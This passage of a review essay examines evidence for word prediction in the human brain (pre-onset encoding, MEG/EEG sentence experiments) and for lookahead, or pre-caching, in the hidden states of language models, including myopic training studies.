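Dependencies might explain the "ocean" result too. GPT-2 chose "ocean" because of words like "deep in the", so "ocean" may well be more closely linked to those words than "rainforest" is. An encoding model could then fit the activity better with "ocean" even if the listener was just processing "deep in the". Running the same analysis on the podcast's sound would be a good test of this.

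### Why the usual corrections fail

Goldstein and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They gave words random vectors, so that neighbouring words would not have similar embeddings, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. If "Sherlock Holmes" appears only once in the data, the regression cannot learn the pair from one occurrence and use it on another. The vectors still predicted brain activity before word onset, which the team took as evidence that the brain was anticipating upcoming words.

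Schönmann and colleagues applied the same correction to the speech sound, and pre-onset encoding remained there too. Removing repeated pairs leaves many other regularities in place. For instance, a noun might follow "the", "a" and "my" once each. No pair repeats, but a short and fairly quiet word comes before the noun each time, and a regression can learn this pattern from the noun's identity alone.

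A more thorough correction is to regress out the previous word. For "my methods", this means using a linear regression to predict the embedding of "methods" from the embedding of "my", then subtracting the prediction. Schönmann and colleagues found that the corrected vectors could no longer predict the vectors of earlier words. But the corrected vectors still predicted the earlier sound, and in natural speech they still predicted it better before predictable words.

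Adjusting the embeddings cannot remove a pattern that is also present in the brain recordings they are used to predict. In the "Sherlock Holmes" example, the corrected vector for "Holmes" no longer resembles the vector for "Sherlock", but it still identifies "Holmes". In the recordings, a response to "Sherlock" still comes before nearly every "Holmes", so an encoding model newly fitted to them can relearn the connection between the "Holmes" vector and that earlier response.

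One of the paper's reviewers asked whether this distinction matters, since people also learn the statistics of language, and prediction might simply be anticipating likely words from those statistics. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a brain, like a sound recording, can register the current word and its statistical links to other words without generating an expectation about the next one. They propose that pre-onset encoding should count as evidence for prediction only if the brain activity contains more information about the upcoming word than a passive baseline, such as the sound, does. Their own MEG results don't meet this standard and, by their comparison, neither do the original podcast results.

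This standard is hard to meet because brain recordings are much noisier than sound recordings. Noise lowers correlations, so a brain that predicts could still fall short of the baseline. Falling short is therefore weak evidence against prediction. Schönmann and colleagues conclude that this kind of result cannot show that the brain predicts, without claiming that it doesn't.

The same doubt applies to decoding, which identifies words from brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues also trained a neural network to do this, and it began to perform above chance about a second before word onset. But a decoder could guess "Holmes" from the brain's response to "Sherlock". Schönmann and colleagues argue that a more powerful decoder might worsen this problem, since it can find subtler dependencies than linear regression can.

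A result from a different kind of model fits this explanation. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to predict ECoG recordings. Prediction accuracy peaked before word onset when the model's input included the 200 milliseconds of audio before the word, and this peak disappeared when the researchers removed that audio. They regard the peak as a natural effect of continuous speech, in which earlier sounds partly predict later words. It may equally reflect the brain's response to the earlier sounds themselves.

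In *Language Models*, a commentary on the work of Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello calls this route to pre-onset encoding a "mirage". He accepts their argument and stresses that encoding models show only correlations, so researchers need experiments that intervene on causes to draw conclusions about mechanisms.

Neither Goldstein, nor his senior co-author Uri Hasson, nor Caucheteux appears to have published a direct answer. The closest is a review that another co-author, Samuel Nastase, posted in *Open reviews* (2025), which addresses a different criticism, that assigning words to the fitting and test sets at random makes the results look better than they should. This happens because brain activity changes slowly and many test words have close neighbours in the fitting set. Nastase says that his work with Hasson's group, including work by Goldstein from 2022, kept stretches of the recording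 together, but the methods section of the podcast paper describes a random split. Keeping stretches together is good practice, but it would not address the original criticism, because "Sherlock" precedes "Holmes" in every part of the story.

### Whether the code is the same before and after onset

Researchers can also accept that pre-onset encoding exists and examine what kind of activity it reflects. Because each moment has its own encoding model, a model for 300 milliseconds before onset and one for 300 milliseconds after it may both succeed with completely different weights. Temporal generalisation tests whether the weights carry over by fitting them at one moment and using them, unchanged, to predict activity at another. If, before "cake" is heard, the brain enters roughly the state that the word will produce, weights fitted after onset should also work before it.

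Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, ran this test on the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners and on the podcast recordings. They also found encoding from about a second before word onset. It hardly changed when they regressed out the previous eight words, and fell only slightly when they also removed repeated word pairs. But weights from the peak, around 300 milliseconds after onset, predicted earlier brain activity only in a narrow window just before the word. This overlap with post-onset encoding could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the pre-onset encoding.

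They then removed the part of the earlier activity that the later activity could predict. The small overlap disappeared, but most of the pre-onset encoding remained. If that encoding had been the word's own representation appearing early, it should have disappeared too.

This is good evidence that most pre-onset encoding is not an early copy of the response to the word, but it is more compatible with pre-activation than the paper's conclusions suggest. Eight words took about two seconds in these recordings, so 400 milliseconds is longer than a typical word, and a listener might well be unable to pre-activate a word any earlier than that in natural speech. Removing the overlap also doesn't show what caused it, because the procedure would remove real pre-activation as well as activity that merely changes slowly.

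The neural code for a word also keeps changing after onset, so weights that fit the brain's response at one moment soon stop fitting it. Azizpour and colleagues note that there seems to be no single stable state that a prediction could reproduce in advance. These changes make a failure to generalise across the onset less surprising.

Their other main test adapted the analysis by Caucheteux and colleagues to these faster recordings. They started with an encoding model that contained the current word's embedding, then added the embeddings of later words. The next word's embedding improved the fit only once that word had begun, typically about 250 milliseconds after the current one. The previous word's embedding improved the fit even after the current word had begun. Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the brain continues to represent words it has heard but does not represent upcoming words.

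This seems to conflict with a result from Goldstein and colleagues, who found that adding the upcoming word's random vector to the previous word's improved the fit before onset. Azizpour and colleagues found no such gain in the podcast data, even when they used only electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area where the original study had found strong pre-onset encoding. Their paper has few significance tests, so it is hard to say how large an effect they could have missed. And as "Sherlock Holmes" illustrates, even a real gain need not come from the brain's predictions.

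The fMRI result might differ because of timing. According to Azizpour and colleagues, Caucheteux and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the words within each 1.5-second scan. Such averages describe the general meaning of a passage better than they describe any single word, so the scans may show that the brain anticipates the gist of what is coming. But because each scan mixes several seconds of activity, they may show only that neighbouring parts of a story are about similar things.

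### Predictions in another format

The journal eLife published *Reassessing prediction in the brain* alongside its reviews, and the editors judged the evidence for the paper's central conclusions incomplete. The main objection came from a reviewer who accepted the temporal generalisation result but not the paper's conclusion from it, because a prediction need not resemble the response to the word it predicts. Many theories hold that the brain represents predictions in a more abstract or compressed form, or as probabilities spread over several candidates. A listener who has heard "the boy will eat" might represent "something edible". This state could differ considerably from the response to the sound of "cake", in which case the test would find no shared code even though the listener was predicting.

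Azizpour and colleagues agreed that temporal generalisation rules out only an early copy of the later response, and promised to make this clearer. They argued that their other test covers the remaining possibilities, because it fits new weights at every moment and so does not require the brain to represent a word the same way before and after onset. Adding the next word's embedding did not improve the fit before the word began, although it should have if the brain represented that word in any form a linear regression could detect.

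This reply is only partly convincing. The brain has to predict from what the listener already knows, which is mostly the preceding text. GPT-2's hidden state for the current word also summarises the preceding text, and GPT-2 uses it to predict the next word. If that hidden state already captures what the brain expects, adding the actual next word will contribute almost nothing, even if the brain predicts constantly. Azizpour and colleagues also found no gain with GloVe vectors, which contain no context, and this is stronger evidence for their view. But the test could still miss a vague expectation such as "something edible", because the embedding of "cake" contains many details that the listener could not have anticipated.

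The other reviewers were concerned that GPT-2 was given only 50 tokens of context, compared with up to 1,024 in the work by Goldstein and colleagues. They were also concerned that the analysis left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which tend to be longer and rarer and may be the words for which prediction matters most. Azizpour and colleagues plan to repeat the analyses with longer contexts and with these words included, and to add significance tests. They also concede that the remaining pre-onset encoding might be explained by stimulus dependencies they could not remove. This position is close to that of Schönmann and colleagues. The two groups share a co-author, Jakub Szewczyk, and both use the recordings of the three listeners.

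An analysis of the same three listeners suggests the opposite. In *Are predictable words processed earlier?*, Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) took hidden states from Meta's LLaMA models before the models received the current word, so the states contained only what the models could anticipate from the earlier text. These states matched brain activity in two periods, one around word onset and the other about 500 milliseconds after it. In the earlier period, deeper layers tended to match later brain activity, and this ordering was clearer for predictable words. Desbordes and colleagues suggest that the ordering may reflect pre-activated meanings.

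Leaving out the current word is a sensible way to isolate what a model anticipates. But the model's hidden state also carries information about the preceding words, which the listener's brain is still processing when the next word begins. The timing pattern is interesting because a simple overlap between neighbouring words doesn't obviously predict it. It would be more persuasive if the sound of the stories did not show the same pattern.

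### Does activity before a word follow a model's probabilities?

In June 2026, Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles* reported that researchers had proved that the brain fires in advance to anticipate upcoming words. The article closely followed a university press release, FAU's *Human brain and AI both work with predictions* (2026). Both describe *The predictive brain* (Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues, 2026), published in NeuroImage. Unlike the encoding studies, it measures how strong brain activity is before a word, but doesn't test whether that activity contains information about which word is coming.

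*The Predictive Brain* (Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, describes the procedure in detail. Twenty-nine people listened to about 50 minutes of a German science fiction audiobook while the researchers recorded MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. The language model BERT assigned a probability to each of 1,376 nouns. Kölbl and colleagues sorted the nouns into ten equal groups by probability and averaged the brain activity within each group.

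After onset, more probable nouns produced weaker responses, as expected from N400 research. Before onset, activity was more negative for more probable nouns, in the last 100 milliseconds before the word for EEG and between 350 and 250 milliseconds before it for MEG. Probability accounted for just under half of the variation among the ten averages in each case (p of about 0.03), compared with 79% for EEG and 75% for MEG after onset. The EEG result before onset is less secure than the MEG result because the researchers examined the 100-millisecond window even though a direct comparison of probable and improbable nouns had found no significant difference in EEG before onset.

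The larger problem is that Kölbl and colleagues did not control for the preceding words. A listener is still processing those words in the last 350 milliseconds before a noun, and probable nouns are likely to follow different words from improbable ones, as they did in the podcast. The MEG difference recurred when they compared the probable nouns with two further random samples of improbable nouns, but there were only 194 probable nouns, so the same ones appeared in every comparison. If the words before those 194 nouns were unusual, the difference would recur whether or not listeners were predicting the nouns.

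The choice of baseline makes the result harder to interpret. To correct for slow drifts, the researchers subtracted the average activity of the last second before each noun. That second includes the periods they searched for anticipation, so a difference just before the noun could partly reflect a difference earlier in the same second. Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, a companion study of the same audiobook, that any such baseline in continuous speech contains language processing. They found distinctive activity before nouns and attribute it to anticipation. But German nouns often follow articles and adjectives, so the activity before a noun would be distinctive even without anticipation.

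Another problem is that BERT, like RoBERTa, uses the words on both sides of a blank, so its probability for a noun depended partly on words the listeners had not yet heard. The journal version adds two LLaMA models, which predict from the preceding text alone, and its abstract reports the same overall pattern. This weakens the objection to the published study, but changing the model does not address the problem of the preceding words.

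In the news article, Patrick Krauss, one of the senior researchers, says that brains and language models increasingly appear to organise language internally in comparable ways. His colleague Achim Schilling cautions that similar results need not mean that the two systems work the same way. The study's comparison uses only the models' output probabilities, and models with quite different hidden states can produce similar probabilities.

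Repeating the analysis on the audiobook's sound would be an easy first check. If the loudness of the speech 300 milliseconds before a noun also varies with the noun's probability, loudness alone could explain the difference in brain activity. A better remedy is to control what listeners hear before the word, which Schönmann and colleagues recommend doing with less natural speech.

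## Brain activity before a word in sentences that make it obvious

Experimenters can reduce the problem of stimulus dependencies by writing their own sentences. "In the crib there is a sleeping …" and "In the hospital there is a newborn …" share no content words, but nearly everyone expects "baby" after both. If brain activity just before the final word is more similar for these two sentences than for two that lead to different words, the similarity is much less likely to come from the words already seen and more likely to come from the shared expectation.

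### Two routes to the same word

Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018), in *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, wrote 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. Both sentences in a pair led readers to expect the same last word, such as "baby", but only one ended with it. The other ended with a plausible but unexpected word, such as "child". In an earlier test, an average of 88% of people had completed a sentence with the expected word. Twenty-six students in Beijing then read all 240 sentences during MEG recording. Each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by an 800-millisecond blank, so readers had a full second between the start of the second-to-last word and the start of the last. At least 30 other sentences separated the two sentences in a pair.

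The analysis was a simple form of representational similarity analysis. For each pair of sentences that led to the same word, such as the crib and hospital sentences, the researchers correlated the readings from the 269 working sensors at each moment. They then averaged the correlations over all such pairs. They did the same for all combinations of sentences that led to different words, such as "baby" and "rose". Both averages increased after every word, because any word appearing on a screen produces a broadly similar response.

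Between 120 and 515 milliseconds after the second-to-last word appeared, the average correlation was 0.074 for sentences leading to the same word and 0.067 for sentences leading to different words (p < 0.001). The difference was small, and 18 of the 26 readers showed it. Wang and colleagues chose this period because the correlations for all sentences combined were highest then, not to favour their hypothesis. One word earlier, when readers had less context, there was no difference.

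Grammar does not explain the result. Half of the expected words were nouns and half were verbs, and sentences whose expected words shared only a word class had an average correlation of 0.068, hardly above the figure for different words.

A harder problem is that two sentences leading to "baby" are bound to be about similar things. "Sleeping" and "newborn" are different words, but both bring babies to mind in these contexts. To check whether the second-to-last word was responsible, Wang and colleagues compared 31 pairs of sentences that shared this word but had different expected endings with 43 pairs that differed in this word but had the same expected ending. Brain activity was still more similar in the pairs with the same expected ending (0.072 against 0.063), but with so few pairs the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

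In the same check, activity one word earlier was more similar for sentences that were about to show the same second-to-last word (0.069 against 0.058, p = 0.03). The researchers tentatively suggest that readers were predicting that word. But across the whole experiment people guessed the second-to-last word only 11% of the time, so a likelier explanation may be that the contexts resembled each other. If so, similar contexts could also contribute to the main result.

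### Anticipating something alive

Most words are not as easy to guess as "baby", but a verb can still narrow the options. For example, people caution other people but unfold objects. Wang, Wlotko and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Evidence for the Prediction of Animacy Features during Language Comprehension*, tested whether readers use the verb to anticipate an animate noun. Animate things have more in common with each other than inanimate things do. A swimmer and a pilot both move, breathe and feel, whereas paper and water share much less. So if readers anticipate something animate after verbs like "cautioned", their brain activity after those verbs should be more similar from one sentence to the next than it is after verbs like "unfolded".

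Thirty-two people read three-sentence stories during combined MEG and EEG recording, and another 40 read them with EEG alone. In both MEG and EEG, activity was more alike after the verbs that call for an animate noun. The effect began around 400 to 500 milliseconds after the verb and ended well before the noun, which came at 1,100 milliseconds. It appeared in 26 of the 32 people with MEG and in two thirds of all 72 with EEG. It was about as large in stories where only 22% of people agreed on the next noun as in those where 68% did, so readers did not seem to need a particular word in mind.

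The effect might reflect differences between the verbs themselves rather than prediction of the noun. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the verbs were in meaning using WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words, and found that the verbs calling for animate nouns were, if anything, slightly less alike. The effect also came after the verb's own N400 had peaked. But part of the meaning of "caution" is that someone receives the warning, so a reader who understands the verb already has a person in mind. This makes it hard to separate understanding the verb from predicting the noun.

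The task may have mattered too. After each story, readers judged whether it made sense, and half of the stories contained a noun of the wrong animacy, as in "they cautioned the drawers". Readers could answer correctly by paying attention to animacy.

Huang, Feng and Qu (2023), in *Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language comprehension*, object that the stories leading up to animate nouns may also have resembled one another, so they replaced the stories with short phrases. In Mandarin, a number needs a classifier before its noun, much like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper", and some classifiers go only with people or animals. Twenty-five people saw a number and a classifier, then a blank screen, then a noun. Before the noun appeared, brain activity was again more alike after the classifiers for animate nouns, even though people agreed on the next noun only about 26% of the time.

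This addresses the problem of the similar stories, but a classifier for people already means something like "person". Huang and colleagues matched the two groups of classifiers for similarity in meaning, but each group had only six. Their participants also had to judge whether each phrase was acceptable.

### Meaning first, then form

The 2018 experiment could not separate the meaning of an expected word like "baby" from its spelling and sound. Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating the pre-activation of word meaning and form during sentence comprehension*, separated meaning from form using words like "bank". A sentence about depositing a check led to "bank". A second, about paying for college, led to "loan", which is related in meaning but looks and sounds different. A third, about the muddy sides of a river, led to the other "bank", which looks and sounds the same but is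 unrelated in meaning. During EEG recording, 33 people read 84 such sets at 700 milliseconds per word.

From 391 to 309 milliseconds before the final word, brain activity was more similar between sentences leading to words with related meanings than between unrelated sentences (p = 0.003). Sentences leading to words with the same form also produced more similar activity than unrelated sentences, from 53 to 8 milliseconds before the final word (p = 0.025). The meaning result held when the researchers compared only sentences whose second-to-last words were equally close in meaning, a control the 2018 study lacked. They conclude that the brain anticipates a word's meaning first and then its form.

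Similar contexts can't easily explain the form result, because banking and rivers have little to do with each other. But the two words share both spelling and sound, so the experiment can't show whether readers anticipated the spelling or the sound. The researchers had not preregistered the experiment, and the form effect lasted only 45 milliseconds.

Angulo-Chavira, Castellón-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*, question the gap of about 300 milliseconds between meaning and form, which may be too long because people process words with two meanings more slowly than other words. They used 94 Spanish sentences leading to 47 ordinary nouns, with an average cloze probability of 93%. For each of the 4,371 pairs of sentences, they scored how close the expected nouns were in meaning and in spelling, and whether they were the same word. They then used regression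 to estimate how much each property contributed to the similarity of the EEG patterns at each moment.

The effect of meaning again peaked first, 662 milliseconds before the final word, followed by spelling at 642 milliseconds and the specific word at 632. A second spelling effect appeared about 110 milliseconds before the word, with no effect of meaning. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues had detected only this later stage of anticipating form.

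The early sequence is not very convincing. The first spelling effect lasted six milliseconds, and its highest t-value was 2.34, barely over the 2.04 threshold for a difference. The researchers had also filtered out activity faster than 30 cycles per second. One cycle at that speed takes 33 milliseconds, so it is hard to establish an order from gaps of 10 or 20 milliseconds. The measure for the specific word combines all three properties, so it doesn't clearly show a separate third stage. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its sample size and for some of the gaps.

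The late spelling effect is more useful because it comes from another laboratory, another language and words with a single form and meaning. It occurs at roughly the same time as the one in the "bank" experiment, although the two don't overlap, and Angulo-Chavira and colleagues looked at that period because of the earlier result. They also summarise a third experiment, on sound, in which Wei and colleagues (2023) found more similar EEG activity before the ends of Chinese idioms when the expected endings shared a syllable. But readers know idioms by heart, so anticipating the sound of an idiom may be closer to reciting it.

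### Slow sentences and obvious endings

These experiments gave readers much more time than they normally have. The table lists the time from the start of the word before the target to the start of the target, except for the animacy stories, where "the" came between the verb and the noun.

| Study | People | Time before the target | People giving the most common ending | Apparently anticipated | When, before the target |
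|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2018) | 26 | 1,000 ms | 88% | The specific word | 880 to 485 ms |
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | 32 with MEG, 72 with EEG | 1,100 ms from the verb | 68% or 22% | Animacy | About 680 to 460 ms |
| Huang and colleagues | 25 | 2,000 ms | 26% | Animacy | Between classifier and noun |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 33 | 700 ms | 88% | Meaning | 391 to 309 ms |
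| | | | | Form | 53 to 8 ms |
| Angulo-Chavira and colleagues | 31 | 800 ms | 93% | Meaning | 672 to 657 ms |
| | | | | Form | 650 to 644 ms and 121 to 103 ms |

People normally read about 249 words per minute, or one every 240 milliseconds. The form effect in the "bank" experiment began 647 milliseconds after the second-to-last word appeared, when someone reading at a normal pace would already be on the word after the predicted one. Even the meaning effect in that experiment, which began after 309 milliseconds, would start too late to precede the predicted word. The effect in the "baby" experiment, which began after 120 milliseconds, would be just early enough. People may predict sooner when they read faster, and Wang and colleagues propose repeating the "bank" experiment at 500 milliseconds per word to see whether the form effect still appears.

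Long pauses also give people time to guess the ending deliberately. The timing is some evidence against this explanation of the meaning effects. A reader who guessed "baby" and kept it in mind should show the shared pattern until the word appeared, but the pattern faded about half a second earlier. Wang and colleagues speculate that the brain may keep a prediction in a form that leaves no detectable activity. That is possible, but it would also make the absence of a pattern uninformative. Deliberate guessing is a more plausible explanation of the form effects, because they appear at the end of the pause.

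Maess, Mamashli and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction Signatures in the Brain*, played 21 people German sentences at natural speed. Some verbs strongly suggested the noun that followed, as in "he drives the car", and others did not, as in "he gets the car". The suggestive verbs produced a larger response than the others between 250 and 400 milliseconds after the verb began, and the nouns that followed them produced a smaller N400. People with a larger difference at the verb also tended to have a larger difference at the noun. Maess and colleagues infer that the brain starts processing a predictable noun before hearing it.

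But "drives" has a richer meaning than "gets", so it might take more work to process even if no noun followed. The two differences could also be linked because some people's brains give stronger signals in an MEG scanner, which would enlarge both. And the experiment measures the amount of activity without testing whether that activity is specific to cars. It shows that brain activity differs at a predictive verb in normal speech, but it can't replace a faster version of the matched-context experiments.

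Very predictable endings are also unusual. People guessed only 28% of the words in the podcast story correctly, compared with 88% and 93% in these sentences. An experiment with obvious endings can show that the brain is able to pre-activate a specific word, but not that it does so routinely. The animacy results matter more for ordinary text, because the effect did not depend on an obvious noun.

All of the samples are modest, and most of the effects are small. The largest sample, in the animacy EEG analysis, had 72 people. The effect was clear in the 40 who were recorded separately but fell just short of significance in the other 32 (p = 0.068). Some earlier findings about prediction have been hard to replicate, notably in studies of how readers respond to "a" and "an", so larger replications would be valuable.

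### What readers anticipate, and how it compares with a model

The evidence is strongest that readers anticipate a word's meaning. Three experiments with different sentences support this, and the "bank" study controlled for the most obvious alternative explanation. There is also reasonable support for anticipation of animacy, a broad category of meaning, though verbs and classifiers partly express animacy themselves. The evidence for anticipation of a word's form is weaker and comes from slow reading of very predictable sentences. These data show little sign that readers anticipate whether a word will be a noun or a verb.

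These experiments compare one moment of anticipation with another, so they don't show that the brain represents an anticipated word in the same way as the word itself. The "baby" pattern changed even during the pause. An analysis by Hubbard and Federmeier (2021), described by Huang and colleagues, came closer to testing this. It compared EEG activity after the final word of a sentence with activity after earlier words. Activity after the second-to-last word resembled activity after the final word more than activity after earlier words did, and the resemblance was stronger when the ending was expected. This suggests some overlap between anticipating a word and reading it, whereas temporal generalisation showed very little overlap in the Sherlock Holmes recordings.

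None of these studies compared brain activity before the word with a language model's vectors. To control their sentences, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked the similarity of the second-to-last words with embeddings from Word2Vec, an older system, and the predictability of those words with GPT-3. In all the studies that measured how close the expected words were in meaning, the researchers used hand-built databases.

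Comparing a model directly with the brain would not be difficult. A researcher could give a model the 94 Spanish sentences without their endings, take the hidden state at the last word of each, and calculate how similar these states are for all 4,371 pairs. The researcher could then test whether pairs with similar hidden states also have similar brain activity. This would test whether the model and the brain share a geometry, which the existing studies leave open. The test would need to control for how similar the contexts are, because the hidden states also reflect context.

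## Upcoming words in the hidden states of language models

Hidden states are much easier to study than brain activity, because researchers can read every number in them without noise and run the same text through a model as often as they like. So they can test fairly easily whether a hidden state contains lookahead, meaning information about words beyond the next one. Whether this information counts as anticipation depends on why it is there, which is harder to find out.

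### Reading later words from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test of whether a model's hidden states contain information about words beyond the next one. The test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At "in", its output distribution only has to favour "New", so Pal and colleagues tested whether the hidden state there also contains information about "York" and "City".

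The researchers' simplest method was a linear map from the hidden state at "in" to the output GPT-J would produce one position later. They also had GPT-J process an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last word with the one from "in". If GPT-J then wrote "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state. Ordinary prompts worked poorly, so they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to draw out as much information as possible.

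The trained prompt recovered GPT-J's choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that only counted how often one token follows another. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token itself was highest in the last layer. It rose from 26% when GPT-J was least confident to 95% when it was most confident. Long names like "New York City" don't explain the overall accuracy, since accuracy on names was slightly lower than average.

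Two features of the tests make these figures look better. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable stretches of text. When they tested the trained prompt on "York", they also supplied the word "New", so GPT-J could draw on its general knowledge of what follows "New". The linear maps did not have this help, and they were right only about 25% of the time in the layer where the trained prompt did best. The researchers also chose in advance how many tokens ahead to look, a limitation that *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds in all the early work of this kind.

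### Two explanations for lookahead

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why hidden states might contain information about upcoming words. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes information at an early position that is useful only at later ones. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. After "the boy will eat", for example, the next token might be "the", "some" or "breakfast". A model can predict it better if its hidden state represents that food is coming, and the same information narrows down the noun after "the", such as "cake". A probe could then find some information about "cake" at "eat" even if training had never rewarded the model for preparing to predict "cake".

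It may seem odd that pre-caching could arise at all, since training scores each position only on its next token. The score is the loss, which is the surprisal of the actual next token, usually with natural logarithms in place of base 2. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. But the prediction of "cake" draws on the hidden state at "eat". A change that makes the state at "eat" more useful later will therefore lower the loss at "cake", and the gradient includes this effect. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, then

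gradient = sum over all i and all j ≥ i of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i train a position to help predict its own next token. The terms with j > i train it to help later positions, and only these can produce deliberate pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read the hidden states at earlier positions, but it is never trained to make those states more useful to later positions.

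They first checked that ordinary training can produce pre-caching when a task requires it. A small two-layer model read a sequence of random numbers. At most positions it had to repeat the current number, but occasionally it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, so it is easier to calculate each one when its number arrives, even though it is of no use at that position. The normal model learned to do this, and a probe found the sine of the current number in its first layer. Even when the model had to give the sum at only one position in a hundred, so that any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed, the normal model's error was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

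Multiplication gave a similar result. When multiplying four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, a normal model got 99% of the answers exactly right, while a myopic one got 26%.

### How much pre-caching ordinary text requires

Wu and colleagues got quite a different result for language. They trained several versions of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

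| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading a normal model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 between normal and myopic training means that the myopic model typically gave the actual next token a probability about 11% lower than the normal model did. Without access to earlier positions, that probability fell to about an eighth of the normal model's. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of the preceding text without learning to prepare for later positions. This is the main evidence for breadcrumbs in small models.

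The third version in the table tests whether normal training makes a model's current prediction worse in order to improve later ones. This version had no need to prepare for later predictions, but it improved on the normal model by only 0.02. Preparation does make current predictions somewhat worse, though. On a long sample from a book, the myopic model did slightly better than the normal one at the first few positions, where there was little earlier text to draw on, and did worse after that.

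Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. But training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so Wu and colleagues started from finished models and trained them further on 10 million short passages. Myopic training therefore had to undo any pre-caching the models had already learned. Larger models may have had more to undo, which could account for some of the growing gap.

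In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence of a conflict between predicting the next token and carrying information for later ones. They inserted an extra position after every token of text. The extra position predicts the next token, and only positions soon after it can read its hidden states. The original position makes no prediction, and all later positions can read its hidden states. This change lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

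Some of the gain came from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained models that had the additional positions but left both jobs to the same hidden states. Separating the jobs improved on these models by about 0.02 at every size, so by this comparison the conflict does not grow with model size. The advantage over another control, which kept all the hidden states permanently available, did grow with size, from 0.008 to 0.021. The two jobs apparently interfere with each other, but the interference is small in models of this size, much as Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2.

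### Three routes by which training creates a feature

A gap in loss shows how much pre-caching is worth overall, but not which features depend on it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace individual features to the parts of the gradient that produced them. For any one hidden state, such as the one at "eat", they distinguish three routes:

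- **Direct:** the feature helps predict the token immediately after "eat".
- **Pre-cached:** the feature helps predict a later token, because later positions read the hidden state at "eat".
- **Shared:** the feature is useful at some other position, and it also appears at "eat" because the model applies the same weights everywhere.

Every part of the gradient belongs to exactly one of these routes, so their contributions add up to the whole gradient. The choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out the shared route, which allows a hidden state to contain a feature that doesn't help predict its own next token or any later one.

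To measure each route's contribution, Rofin and colleagues train a model and use a probe to find the direction of a feature. They then train the model again from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculate how far each route's share of the update moves the feature towards its final form.

They tested the idea on a simple task in which a model sees ten random tokens and must then produce whichever token most often followed "A". Noting that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next random token, but it needs this information later. Models with normal training solved the task almost perfectly, while myopic ones reached only 76%.

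A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also represents which player holds each square, including squares that currently don't affect which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues found that the pre-cached and shared routes both contributed to the representation of these squares, while the direct route contributed nothing measurable. The model represented them less accurately than the squares that did affect legal moves. This result comes from a single training run and covers only the 16 central squares.

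### Children's stories

For language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 means the myopic models typically gave the actual next token less than half the probability that the normal models did.

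The myopic models had nevertheless learned grammar. Probes identified parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words about equally well in both kinds of model, and the direct route contributed more to these features than the pre-cached route did. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a passage came, to which pre-caching contributed more in the middle two layers. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model needs pre-caching to generate coherent text but not to learn simple syntax. They base the claim about coherence on the models' loss, and did not compare the stories that the two kinds of model wrote.

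The gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, partly because the two papers block the gradient at different points. Before a position can attend to an earlier one, the model converts the earlier hidden state into a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before this conversion, so the weights that produce keys and values could still learn from losses at later positions. Rofin and colleagues cut it afterwards, so those weights could learn only from each position's attention to itself. Their myopic models therefore had less opportunity to learn how to pass information between positions, which probably increased the loss even where preparing in advance was unnecessary.

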